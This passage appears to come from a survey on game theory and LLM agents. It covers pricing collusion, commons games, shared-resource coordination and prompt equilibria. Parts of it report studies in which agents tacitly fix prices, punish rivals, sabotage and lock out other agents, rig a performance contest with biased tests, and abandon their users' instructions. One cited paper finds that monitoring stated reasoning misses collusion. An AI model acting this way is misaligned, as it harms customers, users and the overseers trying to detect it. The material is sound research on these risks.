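A large user also has reason to hold back because bidding more raises the price of the capacity it already has. In 2004 Ramesh Johari and John Tsitsiklis proved that this can waste at most a quarter of the link's potential value to its users, provided that each extra unit of capacity is worth no more to a user than the last. In the worst case, one user values capacity at 1 per unit and many very small users value it at 0.5. Giving all of a one-unit link to the large user would produce the highest total value, 1. In equilibrium that user gets only half, and the total is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75.

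Yao and colleagues ran their agents on Google's Gemini Pro, and the outcome depended on the prompt. Agents told to maximise only the current round's payoff moved to the Nash equilibrium. Those told to maximise their total over several rounds changed their actions slowly, and their behaviour depended on where they had started. In the bidding game, agents cooperated under a longer prompt that explained how everyone would save money by lowering bids together, and advised them to signal with a low bid and punish anyone who exploited that bid. This shows that the agents can carry out a collusive strategy, but is weak evidence that they would find one on their own.

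Yao and colleagues call the result the social optimum, but their measure of welfare includes only the bidders. In the two-user example, the bidders' combined payoff rises from 1.0 to 1.8 because the network operator's revenue falls from 1.0 to 0.2. Each user gets half the link in both cases, so the link is used no more efficiently. Gaining at the seller's expense in this way would be called bid-rigging in an auction. The bound that Johari and Tsitsiklis proved covers the value of the capacity to its users but excludes payments, so it does not account for this transfer.

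Their Cournot game is the earlier example with every quantity divided by six. Two buyers value each unit at 15 and pay a price per unit equal to their total purchases. In equilibrium they buy 5 units each, but they would maximize their combined payoff by buying 3.75 each. In one game, both agents began by buying 5 units. One cut its purchase to 4 in round 2, the other followed in round 3, and both reached 3.75 by round 5.

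The researchers then made the opponent buy 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The remaining agent bought 5, although its best response was 4.69. This lowered its own profit by about 0.1 and its opponent's by about 1.8, which looks like punishment. When the opponent dropped to 2.5, the agent returned to 3.75. Perfectly calculating players would not have cooperated, but these agents did until cooperation faded near the end of the game. One agent bought 4.5 in round 9, and an agent played its exact best response in the last round.

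The agents repeatedly mentioned fairness in their written reasoning. One agent that had bid 0.1 against an opponent's 0.2 kept its bid, expecting the opponent to match it and equalise their profits. Agents that did not know another agent's valuation assumed it equalled their own. Agents still chose similar amounts when their valuations differed slightly, but abruptly switched to best responses when the gap was large.

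Yao and colleagues represent this reasoning by giving agent i a modified payoff:

Vᵢ = πᵢ + θᵢ Σⱼ π̂ⱼ − (γᵢ/2) Σⱼ (xᵢ − xⱼ)².

Here πᵢ is the agent's real payoff, π̂ⱼ is its estimate of agent j's payoff, θᵢ is the weight it puts on the others' payoffs and γᵢ is the weight it puts on equal actions. With both weights at zero, the agent plays its ordinary best response, and with θ = 1 and γ = 0 it aims for the highest joint payoff. A weight can be inferred from each move. For example, buying 4 against an opponent's 5 implies θ = (15 − 8 − 5)/5 = 0.4. θ falls as the end approaches or when an opponent takes too much. In the second case γ also rises, then falls again once the opponent makes amends.

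The model describes the agents' reasoning better than it predicts their play. One action per round cannot determine two weights, so the worked examples set one weight to zero and calculate the other. The rule for θ also conflicts with the estimates. It limits θ to the share of rounds remaining, which is 0.6 in the fifth round of ten, but the estimate for that round was 1.

### Private messages and public prices

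*Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (Anthropic, 2026) describes Bertrand games in which three to eight agents had identical wholesale costs and each tried to maximise its own profit. Agents with a private channel began colluding almost immediately. In round 1, one wrote that a price war "just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which niche. By round 3, they had explicitly agreed on price floors. When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board.

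Sellers in a cartel have to agree on a price, which communication links make easier, and notice when someone cheats, which requires observation links. In a repeated game, many prices above the competitive level can be equilibria, and messages let the sellers settle on one quickly. Closing the private channel removed the communication network but left the observation network. Sellers can also use public prices as messages, since one seller can raise its price and wait to see whether the others follow. The agents in the experiment by Fish and colleagues reached high prices with only observation links.

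Restricting what agents can observe may therefore do more than banning messages. When Keppo and colleagues gave one of two patient agents less access to its rival's past prices, the markup over the competitive price fell from 22% to 7%. In Yao and colleagues' games, agents in larger groups also failed to cooperate when they saw only the total of everyone's actions. Yao and colleagues consider this irrational, because the total is all an agent needs to calculate its payoff. But the total doesn't show who took too much, or even how many others there are, so agents would struggle to use it to reward or punish anyone.

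This is the reverse of the public-goods experiment with ten agents, in which agents contributed less when they could see one another's choices. It is also hard to apply to a shop, because customers need to see prices and a seller's agent can visit a rival's page as a customer. A marketplace can close private channels between sellers without inconveniencing anyone else, but the Anthropic result suggests that this may not be enough.

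### Warnings, penalties and extra sellers

Garra tested three remedies in the two-seller market. The first was a warning in the prompt that someone was monitoring the market. The second deducted expected damages from an agent's profits, without explanation to the agent, when prices stayed above the equilibrium. The third added a seller that chose random prices around the old equilibrium of 1.47, which lowers the equilibrium for the two agents to about 1.38.

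| Remedy | Price, cautious prompt | Price, undercutting prompt | Equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.40 | 1.47 |
| Warning | 1.58 | 1.45 | 1.47 |
| Expected damages | 1.51 | 1.43 | 1.47 |
| Random third seller | 1.33 | 1.29 | 1.38 |

The warning helped with the cautious prompt, but six of the seven runs still ended above the equilibrium. Damages worked better, and adding a third seller pushed prices below even the new equilibrium. This ranking is tentative because it rests on one model and seven runs per condition. As Garra points out, a regulator cannot easily add a seller to a real market. Calculating damages requires knowing what the competitive price would have been.

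Adding sellers does not always lower prices. Keppo and colleagues found that three patient agents charged 36% more than the competitive price, compared with 22% for two. The markup fell to 11% with four agents and 3% with five. Pairing a language model with a simpler program that learns by trial and error reduced the two-seller markup to between 2% and 8%, but pairing a larger language model with a smaller one left it at 21%. The smaller model tended to follow the price set by the larger one.

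Sanctions can also be part of the published rules of a market. *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024) found that LLM firms in a Cournot market with several products divided the market between them, each concentrating on its own product. Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026), in *Institutional AI*, used a version with two firms and two products and added a "governance graph", a public list of the states a firm can be in and the events that move it between them. The first sanction for a firm in good standing is a warning, followed by fines of 35%, 75% and finally 100% of its profit for the round, and in the worst case a suspension. A firm can also earn back its good standing. A simple program with no language model monitors the firms' outputs, and each firm's prompt includes its current status.

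The design rests on a condition for deterrence:

pS ≥ Δπ,

where p is the chance that collusion triggers a sanction, S is what the sanction costs the firm and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the Cournot example, Δπ is 112.5 per round. If the rules catch collusion in a quarter of rounds, a sanction has to cost at least 450.

Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran 90 games under each of three regimes, using GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash, alone and in mixed pairs. Severe collusion occurred in 50% of games without rules, 44% with a written ban in the prompt and 6% with the published sanctions. GPT-5 Mini colluded more with the written ban than with no rule. *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that warnings against collusion often failed when nothing in the environment enforced them.

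The sanctions clearly changed what the firms did, but how much customers would gain is less clear. The collusion score measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated each product's market is, and the program that issues the fines monitors the same things. A firm could therefore learn to spread its output enough to avoid a fine without competing much harder. The firms' total profit fell by 16%, but the 427 fines account for some of that. The prices customers paid would be a better test of whether they gained.

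### Telling collusion from inertia and imitation

High, steady prices can also come from agents that hardly think about their prices. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulated a lakeside district of Pokhara, Nepal, with 100 LLM agents, 762 businesses and 3,981 menu items. Some agents owned businesses and could set prices and wages. When 6 tourists arrived per hour instead of 0.5, businesses took in 4.6 times as much money, but wages rose by only 3%, a rise that could be due to chance. About 0.3% of menu items changed price at either level of demand.

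The agents seem to have rarely adjusted prices rather than colluded, although the takings and prices alone might suggest a cartel. They used the pricing tool about 18 times among some 28,000 actions in a run. Regmi and colleagues add that the menus changed little partly by design. The agents were also slow to spend. When 20 of them received 5,000 rupees each, about 97% of the money was unspent 13 days later.

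Matching prices are weak evidence of collusion. Copies of one model often make the same choice, as Anthropic found in other experiments, and agents can copy the prices they see. Identical sellers in a competitive Bertrand market also charge the same price, and Anthropic does not report how far its agents' matched prices were above wholesale cost.

These explanations make different predictions about what happens when an experimenter intervenes:

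| Intervention | Inertia | Imitation | Collusion backed by punishment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start everyone at the competitive price | Prices stay there | Prices stay close together | Prices rise |
| Force one agent to cut its price | The others do nothing | The others copy the cut | The others retaliate, even at a cost to themselves |
| Announce the last round | No change | No change | Agents undercut each other |

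The starting price matters because an agent that starts with a high price and keeps it out of inertia can look collusive. In *Sticky Collusion*, Cahyono (2026) tried to test whether collusion in a Bertrand market persists after its cause is gone, but new agents did not start out pricing competitively, so he could not distinguish persistent collusion from inertia. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026) avoids this problem by starting agents within five cents of the equilibrium price, and reports tacit collusion even with a small model of 7 billion parameters.

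Evidence of retaliation is strongest in the Cournot game that Yao and colleagues ran, where the agent bought more than its best response after its opponent cheated. Fish and colleagues looked for retaliation in ordinary play. Under the cautious prompt, an agent's price rose by 0.10 for each 1.00 increase in its rival's previous price, and by 0.48 for each 1.00 increase in its own. They interpret this as a pattern of reward and punishment that fades over several periods. But a seller that cared only about the current period would also follow its rival, by about 0.4 for each 1.00 under the experiment's demand formula. The observed response is smaller, even after allowing for its build-up over time, so it doesn't show that the agents were punishing their rivals. In Garra's version, the coefficient on an agent's own previous price was 0.92, which points to strong inertia.

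The effect of the time horizon is better evidence that inertia is not the whole explanation. In the study by Keppo and colleagues, short-sighted agents priced competitively in the same market where patient agents did not. Agents' stated reasons are less useful as evidence. *Faithful yet Collusive* (2026) compares these reasons with pricing agents' behaviour and argues that monitoring the reasons cannot detect collusion.

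Imitation is harder to rule out, because it can produce a monopoly price without any threats. Suppose two sellers always match each other's latest price and keep any change that raises their profits. When one raises its price, the other follows, and both earn more until they reach 1.93, the price a cartel would charge. Hiding rivals' prices would prevent this, but threatening to punish secret agreements would not, because the sellers have made no agreement.

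Automatic sanctions need the same care. One of the warning signs in the governance graph is that firms' outputs stay nearly equal for several rounds. Two identical firms competing as the Cournot model predicts would trigger it, because each would produce 30 units in every round.

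## Shared resources and agents with separate users

LLM agents that work for different people can face what economists call the commons problem whenever they draw on one budget, calendar or server. The name comes from pastures that herders could ruin by each adding one more animal. Overfishing a shared stock likewise brings a brief benefit, and then everyone loses. By contrast, customers gain when two competing firms produce more than a cartel would.

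### What one extra ton costs

Suppose five people fish in a lake that holds at most 100 tons of fish. After each month's catch, the remaining fish double, up to that limit. If each person takes 10 tons, 50 tons remain and grow back to 100, so the group can keep this up indefinitely.

Now suppose one of them, A, takes 20 tons in the first month. Only 40 tons remain, and they grow to 80. To bring the lake back to 100, the group has to leave 50 tons in the second month, so it can catch only 30, or 6 each.

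| Choices | A's catch over two months | Each other person's catch | Stock in month 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone takes 10 a month | 20 | 20 | 100 |
| A takes 20, then everyone takes 6 | 26 | 16 | 100 |
| Everyone takes 20 in month 1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

A gains a net 6 tons by overfishing, while the group loses a net 10. For each extra ton A catches, the group loses 2 tons a month later, but A's share of that loss is only a fifth, or 0.4 tons. If n users share the loss equally, the one who overfishes loses 2/n tons per extra ton, and so gains overall whenever there are more than two users. A sole owner would lose 2 tons for each extra ton caught.

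Emptying the lake in the first month is a Nash equilibrium, because someone who holds back while the others grab everything saves no fish. Each person gets 20 tons, compared with 120 from a year of restraint, so the price of anarchy over a year is at least 6. As in the repeated Cournot game, the threat of retaliation can also make restraint an equilibrium, unless everyone knows which month is the last. If the others take 10 tons each, A could take the remaining 60 at once, but restraint would give A the same amount in only six months.

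### Language models at the lake

Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, simulated this lake in GovSim, along with a pasture and a polluted river that follow the same arithmetic. Each month, five copies of a model chose their catches in private, then saw everyone's catches and talked. If the stock fell below 5 tons, it never recovered. The table gives results for some of the models, averaged over the three settings.

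| Model | Runs that lasted 12 months | Average catch per agent (120 is sustainable) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53% | 66 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 47% | 59 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 40% | 62 |
| Qwen-110B | 20% | 36 |
| GPT-4 | 7% | 32 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0% | 20 |

Llama 3 70B and several smaller models emptied the resource in the first month. Llama 3 70B's catch of 20 equals the payoff of the bad equilibrium, though the agents did not necessarily reason their way to it. When Piatti and colleagues asked the models to choose a catch outside the group game, they chose a sustainable amount at most 30% of the time, and models that did so more often also kept the resource going longer. Much of the collapse was therefore probably due to poor planning rather than strategic greed.

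Runs lasted four months longer on average when the agents' memory included a sentence saying that the resource would shrink if everyone took more than a stated amount. Piatti and colleagues based the sentence on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. But it also saved agents from having to calculate the sustainable limit, which alone could explain the gain.

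Deliberately adding a greedy agent did harm. Four GPT-4o agents had three months to settle into a pattern before a newcomer that pursued only its own profit joined them. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%, and the average catch fell by almost half.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) tested eight newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher fishery. Each agent needed 7 tons a month and dropped out for good if its catch and savings could not cover that. With the usual 100-ton lake, five agents needed 35 of the 50 tons they could safely take each month, yet all five lasted the year in only 52.5% of runs. Several of these models are small, so today's strongest ones may do better.

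### Rules, penalties and moral framing

Rehm also let the agents write laws as short programs, vote on them and live under the ones that passed. Nearly half of their proposals were catch limits. Survival without starvation rose to 75%, although the difference was no longer statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons.

Laws helped much less when the lake could not feed everyone. In the hardest version, its capacity fell to 56 tons, which yields 28 a month, 7 short of what five agents need. Only 2.5% of the groups with laws avoided starvation. Agents often proposed removing a member, but across all versions they passed only 1.6% of the proposals whose preview named the victim. In a separate test, agents passed one law 8% of the time when the preview named the agent to be removed, and 55% of the time when the removal lay in the future and the preview showed no victim.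 A shared treasury of 100 units raised survival to 27.5%, usually with all five agents still present. The treasury could have covered a shortfall of 7 a month for 14 months, so most groups still failed to use the resources they had.

Agents can also pay to punish one another directly. In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) had seven agents play a public-goods game for 15 rounds. Each round, an agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, then decided how much of its 20 tokens to contribute. Members of the group with sanctions received another 20 tokens and could spend 1 to give a peer 1 token or take away 3. If all seven join that group, an agent gains about 15 tokens by contributing nothing. The other six could cancel this gain by spending one token each, but each keeps more tokens if the others do the punishing, so agents have an incentive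 to free-ride on punishment too.

Conventional models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 contributed 14 to 19 tokens on average, while OpenAI's early reasoning models contributed 5 to 13. The conventional models rarely punished anyone, whereas people in the original experiment punished more often than they rewarded. But more reasoning does not always hurt a group. In Rehm's hardest fishery, extended reasoning raised survival without starvation from 2.5% to 27.5%, although every successful group had removed at least one member.

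Moral framing can change agents' behaviour even when payoffs stay the same. In *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge*, Backmann, Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues (2025) presented defection as breaking a contract, violating users' privacy or polluting. All nine models cooperated more than in a neutral version, but the size of the increase varied widely. GPT-4o's cooperation rate rose from 20% to 68%, and Qwen3-235B's from 0% to 8%. An operator who relies on an agent's moral behaviour to protect a shared resource therefore has to test the particular model.

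### Cooperating without adapting

In the collective-risk game of Huynh and colleagues, six players pay into a shared pool instead of taking from one, as they do in the lake game. If the pool ends below 120, they risk losing their savings in a catastrophe. Most of the models paid about an equal share whatever the risk, whereas human groups in an earlier experiment with the same rules reached the target in half of their games at a 90% risk and in none at 10%.

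If every player pays exactly the equal share, one skipped payment of 2 in the last round leaves the pool at 118, short of the target of 120. The player who skips cuts its expected savings from 20 units to 2.2 when missing the target carries a 90% risk of losing everything, so skipping is a mistake rather than successful free-riding. Qwen3-235B still skipped 92% of the time when the pool was 12 units short before the final round, or 2 per player. Six copies of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target, but groups of five copies and one Qwen agent reached it in only 11 of 30 games.

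The agents responded to their partners, but seldom in the most profitable way. GPT-5.6 Luna sensibly cut its payments to about half a share when its five partners were Grok agents that overpaid. Qwen paid more when its partners paid nothing, and kept paying after the target was out of reach. When partners followed fixed rules, partner type explained 69 to 92% of the variation in what four of the models paid, while risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%. Risk would have explained half of the variation for a player that always chose its best response.

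Owners could make matters worse by copying whichever agent earns most. Within a group, the player that pays least always ends up with more than the others, even if it has caused the group to fail. When Huynh and colleagues simulated this selection within one group of six, it favoured Qwen. At a 90% risk, groups selected this way reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random. In a population of 30 that mixed across groups, selection favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk, because agents no longer competed only with members of their own group.

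### One agent each, or one agent for everyone

In all these games, each agent either pursued its own interests or had a prompt that stated none, but deployed agents usually work for someone. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when several users share a resource and each sends a separate agent. They wrote 77 scenarios in four settings and ran them with five frontier models.

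| Setting | What the users share | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|
| API key | A budget of computing tokens | The value of the jobs completed |
| Merge queue | A machine that tests code before a release | Getting the most valuable changes in on time |
| Clinic | An appointment calendar | Booking urgent patients and rebooking anyone displaced |
| Personal assistant | A group meal order or trip booking | Honouring one user's explicit request |

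In each scenario, the researchers compared a single agent serving every user (the coordinator) with a team of agents that each served one user. Only some teams could exchange messages.

In one scenario, four users share an API key with a budget of 100 million tokens, but their 92 jobs need 288 million. The jobs start automatically and, if no agent intervenes, use 320,000 tokens a minute. They exhaust the budget in a little over five hours, when 90 of the 92 are only about a third done. Someone has to stop some jobs early so that others can finish. One user, Nadia, needs her results for an executive review on Monday, while another, Rosa, says hers can wait until Friday. A coordinator reads both messages at the start, but in a team of agents, only Rosa's agent knows that she can wait, and stopping her jobs would help everyone except her.

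Teams did worse than the coordinator in all four settings, and teams that couldn't exchange messages failed completely in two of the settings. In the personal-assistant setting, the coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as teams that could exchange messages. In the API-key setting, the coordinator's advantage was clearest for groups of 8 or 16 users. Adding a team lead in that setting raised scores by 13 to 57 percentage points of the best possible result, depending on the team's size and the lead's powers. The lead was also told to put tokens where they did the most good and not to aim for equal shares, so some of that gain may come from the advice.

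Paliskara and colleagues attribute the gap to several causes. As teams grew, fewer agents took part. In 96% of the runs with sixteen GPT-5.6 Terra agents, no agent tried to act in the last third of the time. Agents also left work unfinished, overrode one another's changes and made unsupported claims about what people wanted. Depending on the model, 65 to 77% of the personal-assistant runs included at least one override, but the researchers did not establish that overrides caused the failures.

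Late messages were a more specific cause. In 94 to 99% of the personal-assistant runs that ended with an order, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order. But that agent had the request in its context when it ordered in only 47 to 67% of these runs, because it could check out before its next messages arrived. The order met the request 56 to 68% of the time when the agent had the request in context, and 19 to 36% of the time when it did not.

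The researchers then reran failed cases with a rule that blocked checkout while messages were unread. Claude Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73% of these cases, compared with 46% in an unchanged rerun. Claude Sonnet 5 teams honoured it in 62% with the rule and 30% without it. Letting only a lead check out the dinner order made almost no difference, although this remedy had worked for the token budget.

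### The same model with different users

Because the coordinator and the team ran on the same model, the gap comes from how the system divides users, knowledge and control among the copies. Cooperation therefore depends on this arrangement as well as on the model, and a safety test on a single agent would not detect the arrangement's effect.

It is harder to say how much of the gap comes from agents serving different users. The token budget creates the same incentive as the lake, since an agent that stops its own user's jobs bears the loss for that user while the others share the gain. But the coordinator also had more information and did not have to wait for anyone. In the dinner scenarios, many of the requests were generous. One user with coeliac disease asked for two cheap side dishes so that the budget would feed the others properly. Agents trying to secure resources for their own users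 would have had no reason to refuse his request. The rule about unread messages did not change whom each agent served, yet it recovered many failed cases, which suggests that poor communication caused much of the trouble in that setting.

A cleaner test would give every agent in a team all the users' messages while still assigning each agent to one user. If the gap remained, loyalty would be a better explanation than missing information.

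Anthropic set up a conflict in which at most one user could get what they had asked for, whereas the lake allows a compromise that suits everyone. Three copies of a Claude model were each told to rewrite the same backend, the part of a program that runs on a server, in a different programming language. None of them knew at first that the others existed.

With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another's work and protect their own. Anthropic ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model and sorted the endings into force, where one agent locked the others out; passivity, where all but one gave up; truce, where all agreed to a resolution; and no settlement. Claude Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended in force or never settled. Opus 4.8 and Mythos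 Preview mostly settled within two hours, though in some episodes with either Mythos model, an agent first locked the others out and then reversed it.

A truce between agents does not necessarily serve their users. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to settle their conflict with a performance contest, and the losers dropped their users' instructions. The agent working in Rust, one of the competing programming languages, looked for tests that would seem neutral but favour Rust. In other episodes, the agents cleaned up the damage and asked a human to step in, which is better when only the users can decide whose instruction should take priority.

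Agents can also ruin a shared resource without any such hostility. In Anthropic's other experiment, agents managed queues of jobs for a system with limited capacity and had no other means to coordinate. They set up programs that requested a slot 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests and 117 accepted jobs. As in the El Farol bar game, the agents crowded one another out by acting alike. If a job's chance of acceptance depends on its share of all requests, an agent gains by sending more requests when the others don't, but no agent gains when they all do. Anthropic does not report how many jobs a well-run queue would have accepted, so the number lost to the excess requests is unknown.

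### Does the graph matter when there is one pool?

When agents share a single pool, the interaction network is complete, because whatever one agent takes reduces what is left for all the others. No rearrangement of links can protect a careful agent from a greedy one. The number of agents still matters, because each bears a smaller share of the damage it causes when there are more of them. The observation and communication networks can still vary.

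Relationships that exist only in the prompt can change agents' behaviour. In *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Shang and colleagues (2026) told GovSim agents that certain pairs were on good or bad terms, without changing the pool or who could talk to whom. With three agents, positive relationships gave clearly better results than negative ones in 10 of 12 comparisons. With five agents, they also arranged the stated relationships as a chain, a star or a tree, but the effect of these shapes depended on the model. Compared with prompts that didn't mention relationships, prompts with positive ones barely changed GPT-4.1's results, often improved Llama 3.3's and had mixed effects on two other models.

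Agents that share one pool can also have unequal power. *Cooperate or Collapse* gives every agent the same rights, whereas *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) studies a pool in which one agent may take everything that remains. A graph of who affects whom would look the same in both cases, so it would omit the difference in power, which matters most.

### Quotas, messages and a common agent

Different remedies change different parts of the game. The table applies four of them to the lake, starting from a catch of 10 tons each.

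| Remedy | A's gain from one extra ton | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 | Nothing |
| Enforced quota of 10 tons | A cannot take it | The available actions |
| Fine of 1 ton per extra ton | 0.6 − 1 = −0.4 | The payoffs |
| Messages | 0.6 | What users know and expect of one another |
| One agent serving all five | 1 − 2 = −1 | Who the player is |

A quota works even on an agent that ignores its incentives, if someone sets it correctly and can enforce it. A limit of 10 tons is safe in a full lake but too high once the stock has fallen to 80 tons, when a sustainable catch is 8. Quotas also can't increase the supply of fish, as Rehm's hungriest groups found. To deter overfishing, a fine has to exceed 0.6 tons per extra ton, or 1.2 if the operator detects only half of the offences, and it works only on agents that care about the loss.

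Messages don't remove the temptation to overuse a shared resource, but they can help its users agree on restraint and warn one another about overuse. Without discussion, the better models in GovSim overused the resource by 22% more. Agents can sometimes manage without messages if they all derive the same plan. *Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) removed communication from GovSim and had each agent use the shared situation and its own public role to work out how to divide the task. The total catch was 400, compared with 207 when agents tried to predict one another's moves. Messages can also fail because agents act before reading them, as happened at checkout with the dinner orders.

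A common agent removes the temptation to take extra because it counts the whole loss. Separate agents can get the same effect if they all follow the rule of considering what would happen if all five took an extra ton. *Kant-Q* (2026) tests this idea in the GovSim fishery with simple learning programs instead of language models. Programs that learned separately caught an average of 113 tons each over a year, while a method that learned one action for everyone gave each the full 120. The difference is small, so separate learners can avoid destroying a commons if they have enough practice and value the future.

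A coordinator still has to decide whose jobs to drop. Rosa said she could wait, but users who know that one agent will weigh their claims have a reason to call every job urgent. Users may also refuse to share an agent with a rival, sometimes with good reason. Five fishing firms that let one agent set their catches might save the lake's fish, but the same agent could cut the catch further to raise the price.

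## Games in which the choice is a prompt, a target or a program

A firm that sells through an LLM agent writes the instructions, and the model sets the prices. In the pricing experiment by Fish and colleagues, agents charged more under the cautious prompt than under the one that suggested undercutting. A firm is therefore already competing with its rival when it chooses between those two prompts, even if it never looks at a price.

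### Who is the player?

*Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026) describes two games, one above the other. In the base game, the models act against each other, for example by setting prices. In the selection game above it, each deployer chooses a model from its portfolio. The deployer weighs what a model earns against what it costs to run, and can pick a different model in the next round.

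Treating the model, rather than the person it advises, as the player does not always change the prediction. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) studies models that each advise many people in the same game. If every model advises people in only one role, such as buyers or sellers, the possible equilibrium outcomes are exactly the mixed Nash equilibria of the original game. A model that advises only buyers gains when they gain, and it can produce any mix of actions by giving different buyers different advice. The proof does not cover a model that advises both sides, because its payoff depends on both sides' payoffs, like that of the single coordinator that served every user of a shared budget.

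The prediction can also change when the deployer cannot get its model to take every action it wants, which is usually the case for someone writing a prompt.

### An equilibrium in prompts

*Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games* defines an equilibrium for this case. Player A chooses a prompt x and player B a prompt y. A fixed model turns each prompt, together with what the player knows, into probabilities over actions. The prompts x* and y* form a *reasoning equilibrium* if

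U_A(x*, y*) ≥ U_A(x, y*) for every prompt x that A could use,

and the same holds for B. Here U_A is A's expected payoff from the actions that the prompts produce. The resulting action probabilities are the *behavioural equilibrium*.

Suppose two deployers, A and B, play the prisoner's dilemma through a model, with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and each chooses one of two prompts. "Be a good partner" makes the model cooperate 80% of the time, and "earn all you can" makes it cooperate 20%. The table gives expected payoffs, with A's first.

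| | B: good partner | B: earn all you can |
|---|---|---|
| A: good partner | 2.76, 2.76 | 0.84, 3.84 |
| A: earn all you can | 3.84, 0.84 | 1.56, 1.56 |

The prompt "Earn all you can" earns a deployer more whatever the rival does, so both deployers use it. Their agents still cooperate a fifth of the time, which is not a Nash equilibrium in actions, because a deployer that could control its agent's moves directly would always defect and earn 1.80 against this rival. Both deployers earn more than the 1 from mutual defection because neither has a prompt that makes its model defect every time. If one found such a prompt, it would use it, the other would do the same, and both would drop to 1.

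The LLM-Nash paper points out that, against a fixed opponent, a player who can choose any action does at least as well as one who can choose only among prompts. In a game, however, a larger choice of prompts may not help, because the opponent responds.

The paper's example is rock-paper-scissors. One of A's prompts leads to rock, paper and scissors with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, and one of B's leads to them with probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Each player's other prompt makes all three moves equally likely. The paper gives A a payoff of 0.075 when both use the uneven prompts and calls that pair an equilibrium. The stated probabilities actually give A a payoff of 0 for all four pairs of prompts, so every pair is an equilibrium. If A's payoff were 0.075, the uneven pair would not be an equilibrium, because B could avoid its loss by switching to the even prompt. The example still shows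 how choosing a prompt differs from choosing an action. If B could choose its moves freely, it would always play scissors against A's uneven prompt, which leads to paper 60% of the time, and earn 0.4 on average.

An equilibrium is certain to exist if each deployer has a finite set of prompts and can choose among them at random, because the prompt game is then an ordinary finite game and Nash's existence theorem applies. Without random choice, there may be no equilibrium. For example, in matching pennies with one prompt for heads and one for tails, the losing deployer would always switch prompts. Choosing prompts at random could also help when a model is bad at randomising its own moves, because the deployer can toss a coin and send the corresponding prompt. The paper does not prove that an equilibrium exists when the set of prompts is infinite.

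*Game Theory Meets LLM and Agentic AI* (Zhu, 2025) applies the framework to computer security and adds a version in which one player commits first, as a defender does when an attacker can observe the defences.

### Choosing whom to speak for

A deployer might also choose whose opinions its agent expresses. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) model accounts on a social network that compete for attention. Each agent's strategy is a set of weights over groups of people, and the weights add up to 1. An agent with a weight of 0.7 on one group and 0.3 on another answers like the first 70% of the time and like the second 30%. Each agent therefore chooses a few numbers instead of choosing among all possible texts.

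Agent m chooses its weights w_m to maximise

u_m = α·(a·w_m) − γ·(w_mᵀCw_m) − δ·Σ(w_m·w_k).

The first term rewards speaking for large groups, where the list a gives each group's share of the audience. The second penalises inconsistency, based on a table C of how much the groups disagree. The third penalises similarity to every other agent k. A platform's ranking rules would in effect set α, γ and δ.

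In equilibrium, an agent gains nothing by moving a little weight from one group to another. For M agents, this condition gives

w* = (2γC + (M − 1)δI)⁻¹(αa − λ1),

where I is the identity matrix, 1 is a list of ones and λ makes the weights add up to 1. All the agents choose the same weights. Apart from a few exceptional ratios of δ to γ, this is the only equilibrium in which every group gets some weight. If the formula gives any group zero or less, no such equilibrium exists, and at least one group gets nothing.

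Suppose R is half the audience, and P and Q are a quarter each. P and Q disagree with each other by 1 unit, and each disagree with R by 2 units. With two agents, R's weight is (0.25α + 0.5δ)/(4γ + 1.5δ).

| α (attention) | γ (consistency) | δ (difference from others) | Weight on R |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.14 |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 0.10 |

With strong pressure for consistency, the largest group gets almost no weight. Wang and colleagues call a weight below 0.05 *political exclusion*. To remedy this, they raise δ, which makes neglected groups more attractive because the other agents aren't serving them. The agents still all choose the same weights, but those weights are spread more evenly across the groups. Adding agents has the same effect, because the formula multiplies δ by M − 1. Five agents with δ = 1 would also give R 10%.

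The researchers used existing small models of political and regional groups, trained their own on personality data, and calculated the equilibrium for many values of the three coefficients. With one model, neuroticism was the most common trait in the data but fell below 0.05 when consistency was weighted heavily. With another, raising δ from 0 to 1 largely ended the exclusion of conscientiousness. These tests show what the formula implies rather than how LLM agents behave, because no agent chose its own target.

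Wang and colleagues' conclusion that reasoning models make exclusion worse needs correcting. They base this partly on how often a trait's weight fell below 0.05, which happened in 4.5% of settings for a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B and in 0.5% for the ordinary version. These figures leave out the settings where some group must get nothing, which the reported rates imply are about 55% of the total for the ordinary model and 10% for the reasoning one. When those settings are included, the ordinary model excludes some group more often. Including them does not reverse the comparison between the 7-billion-parameter models.

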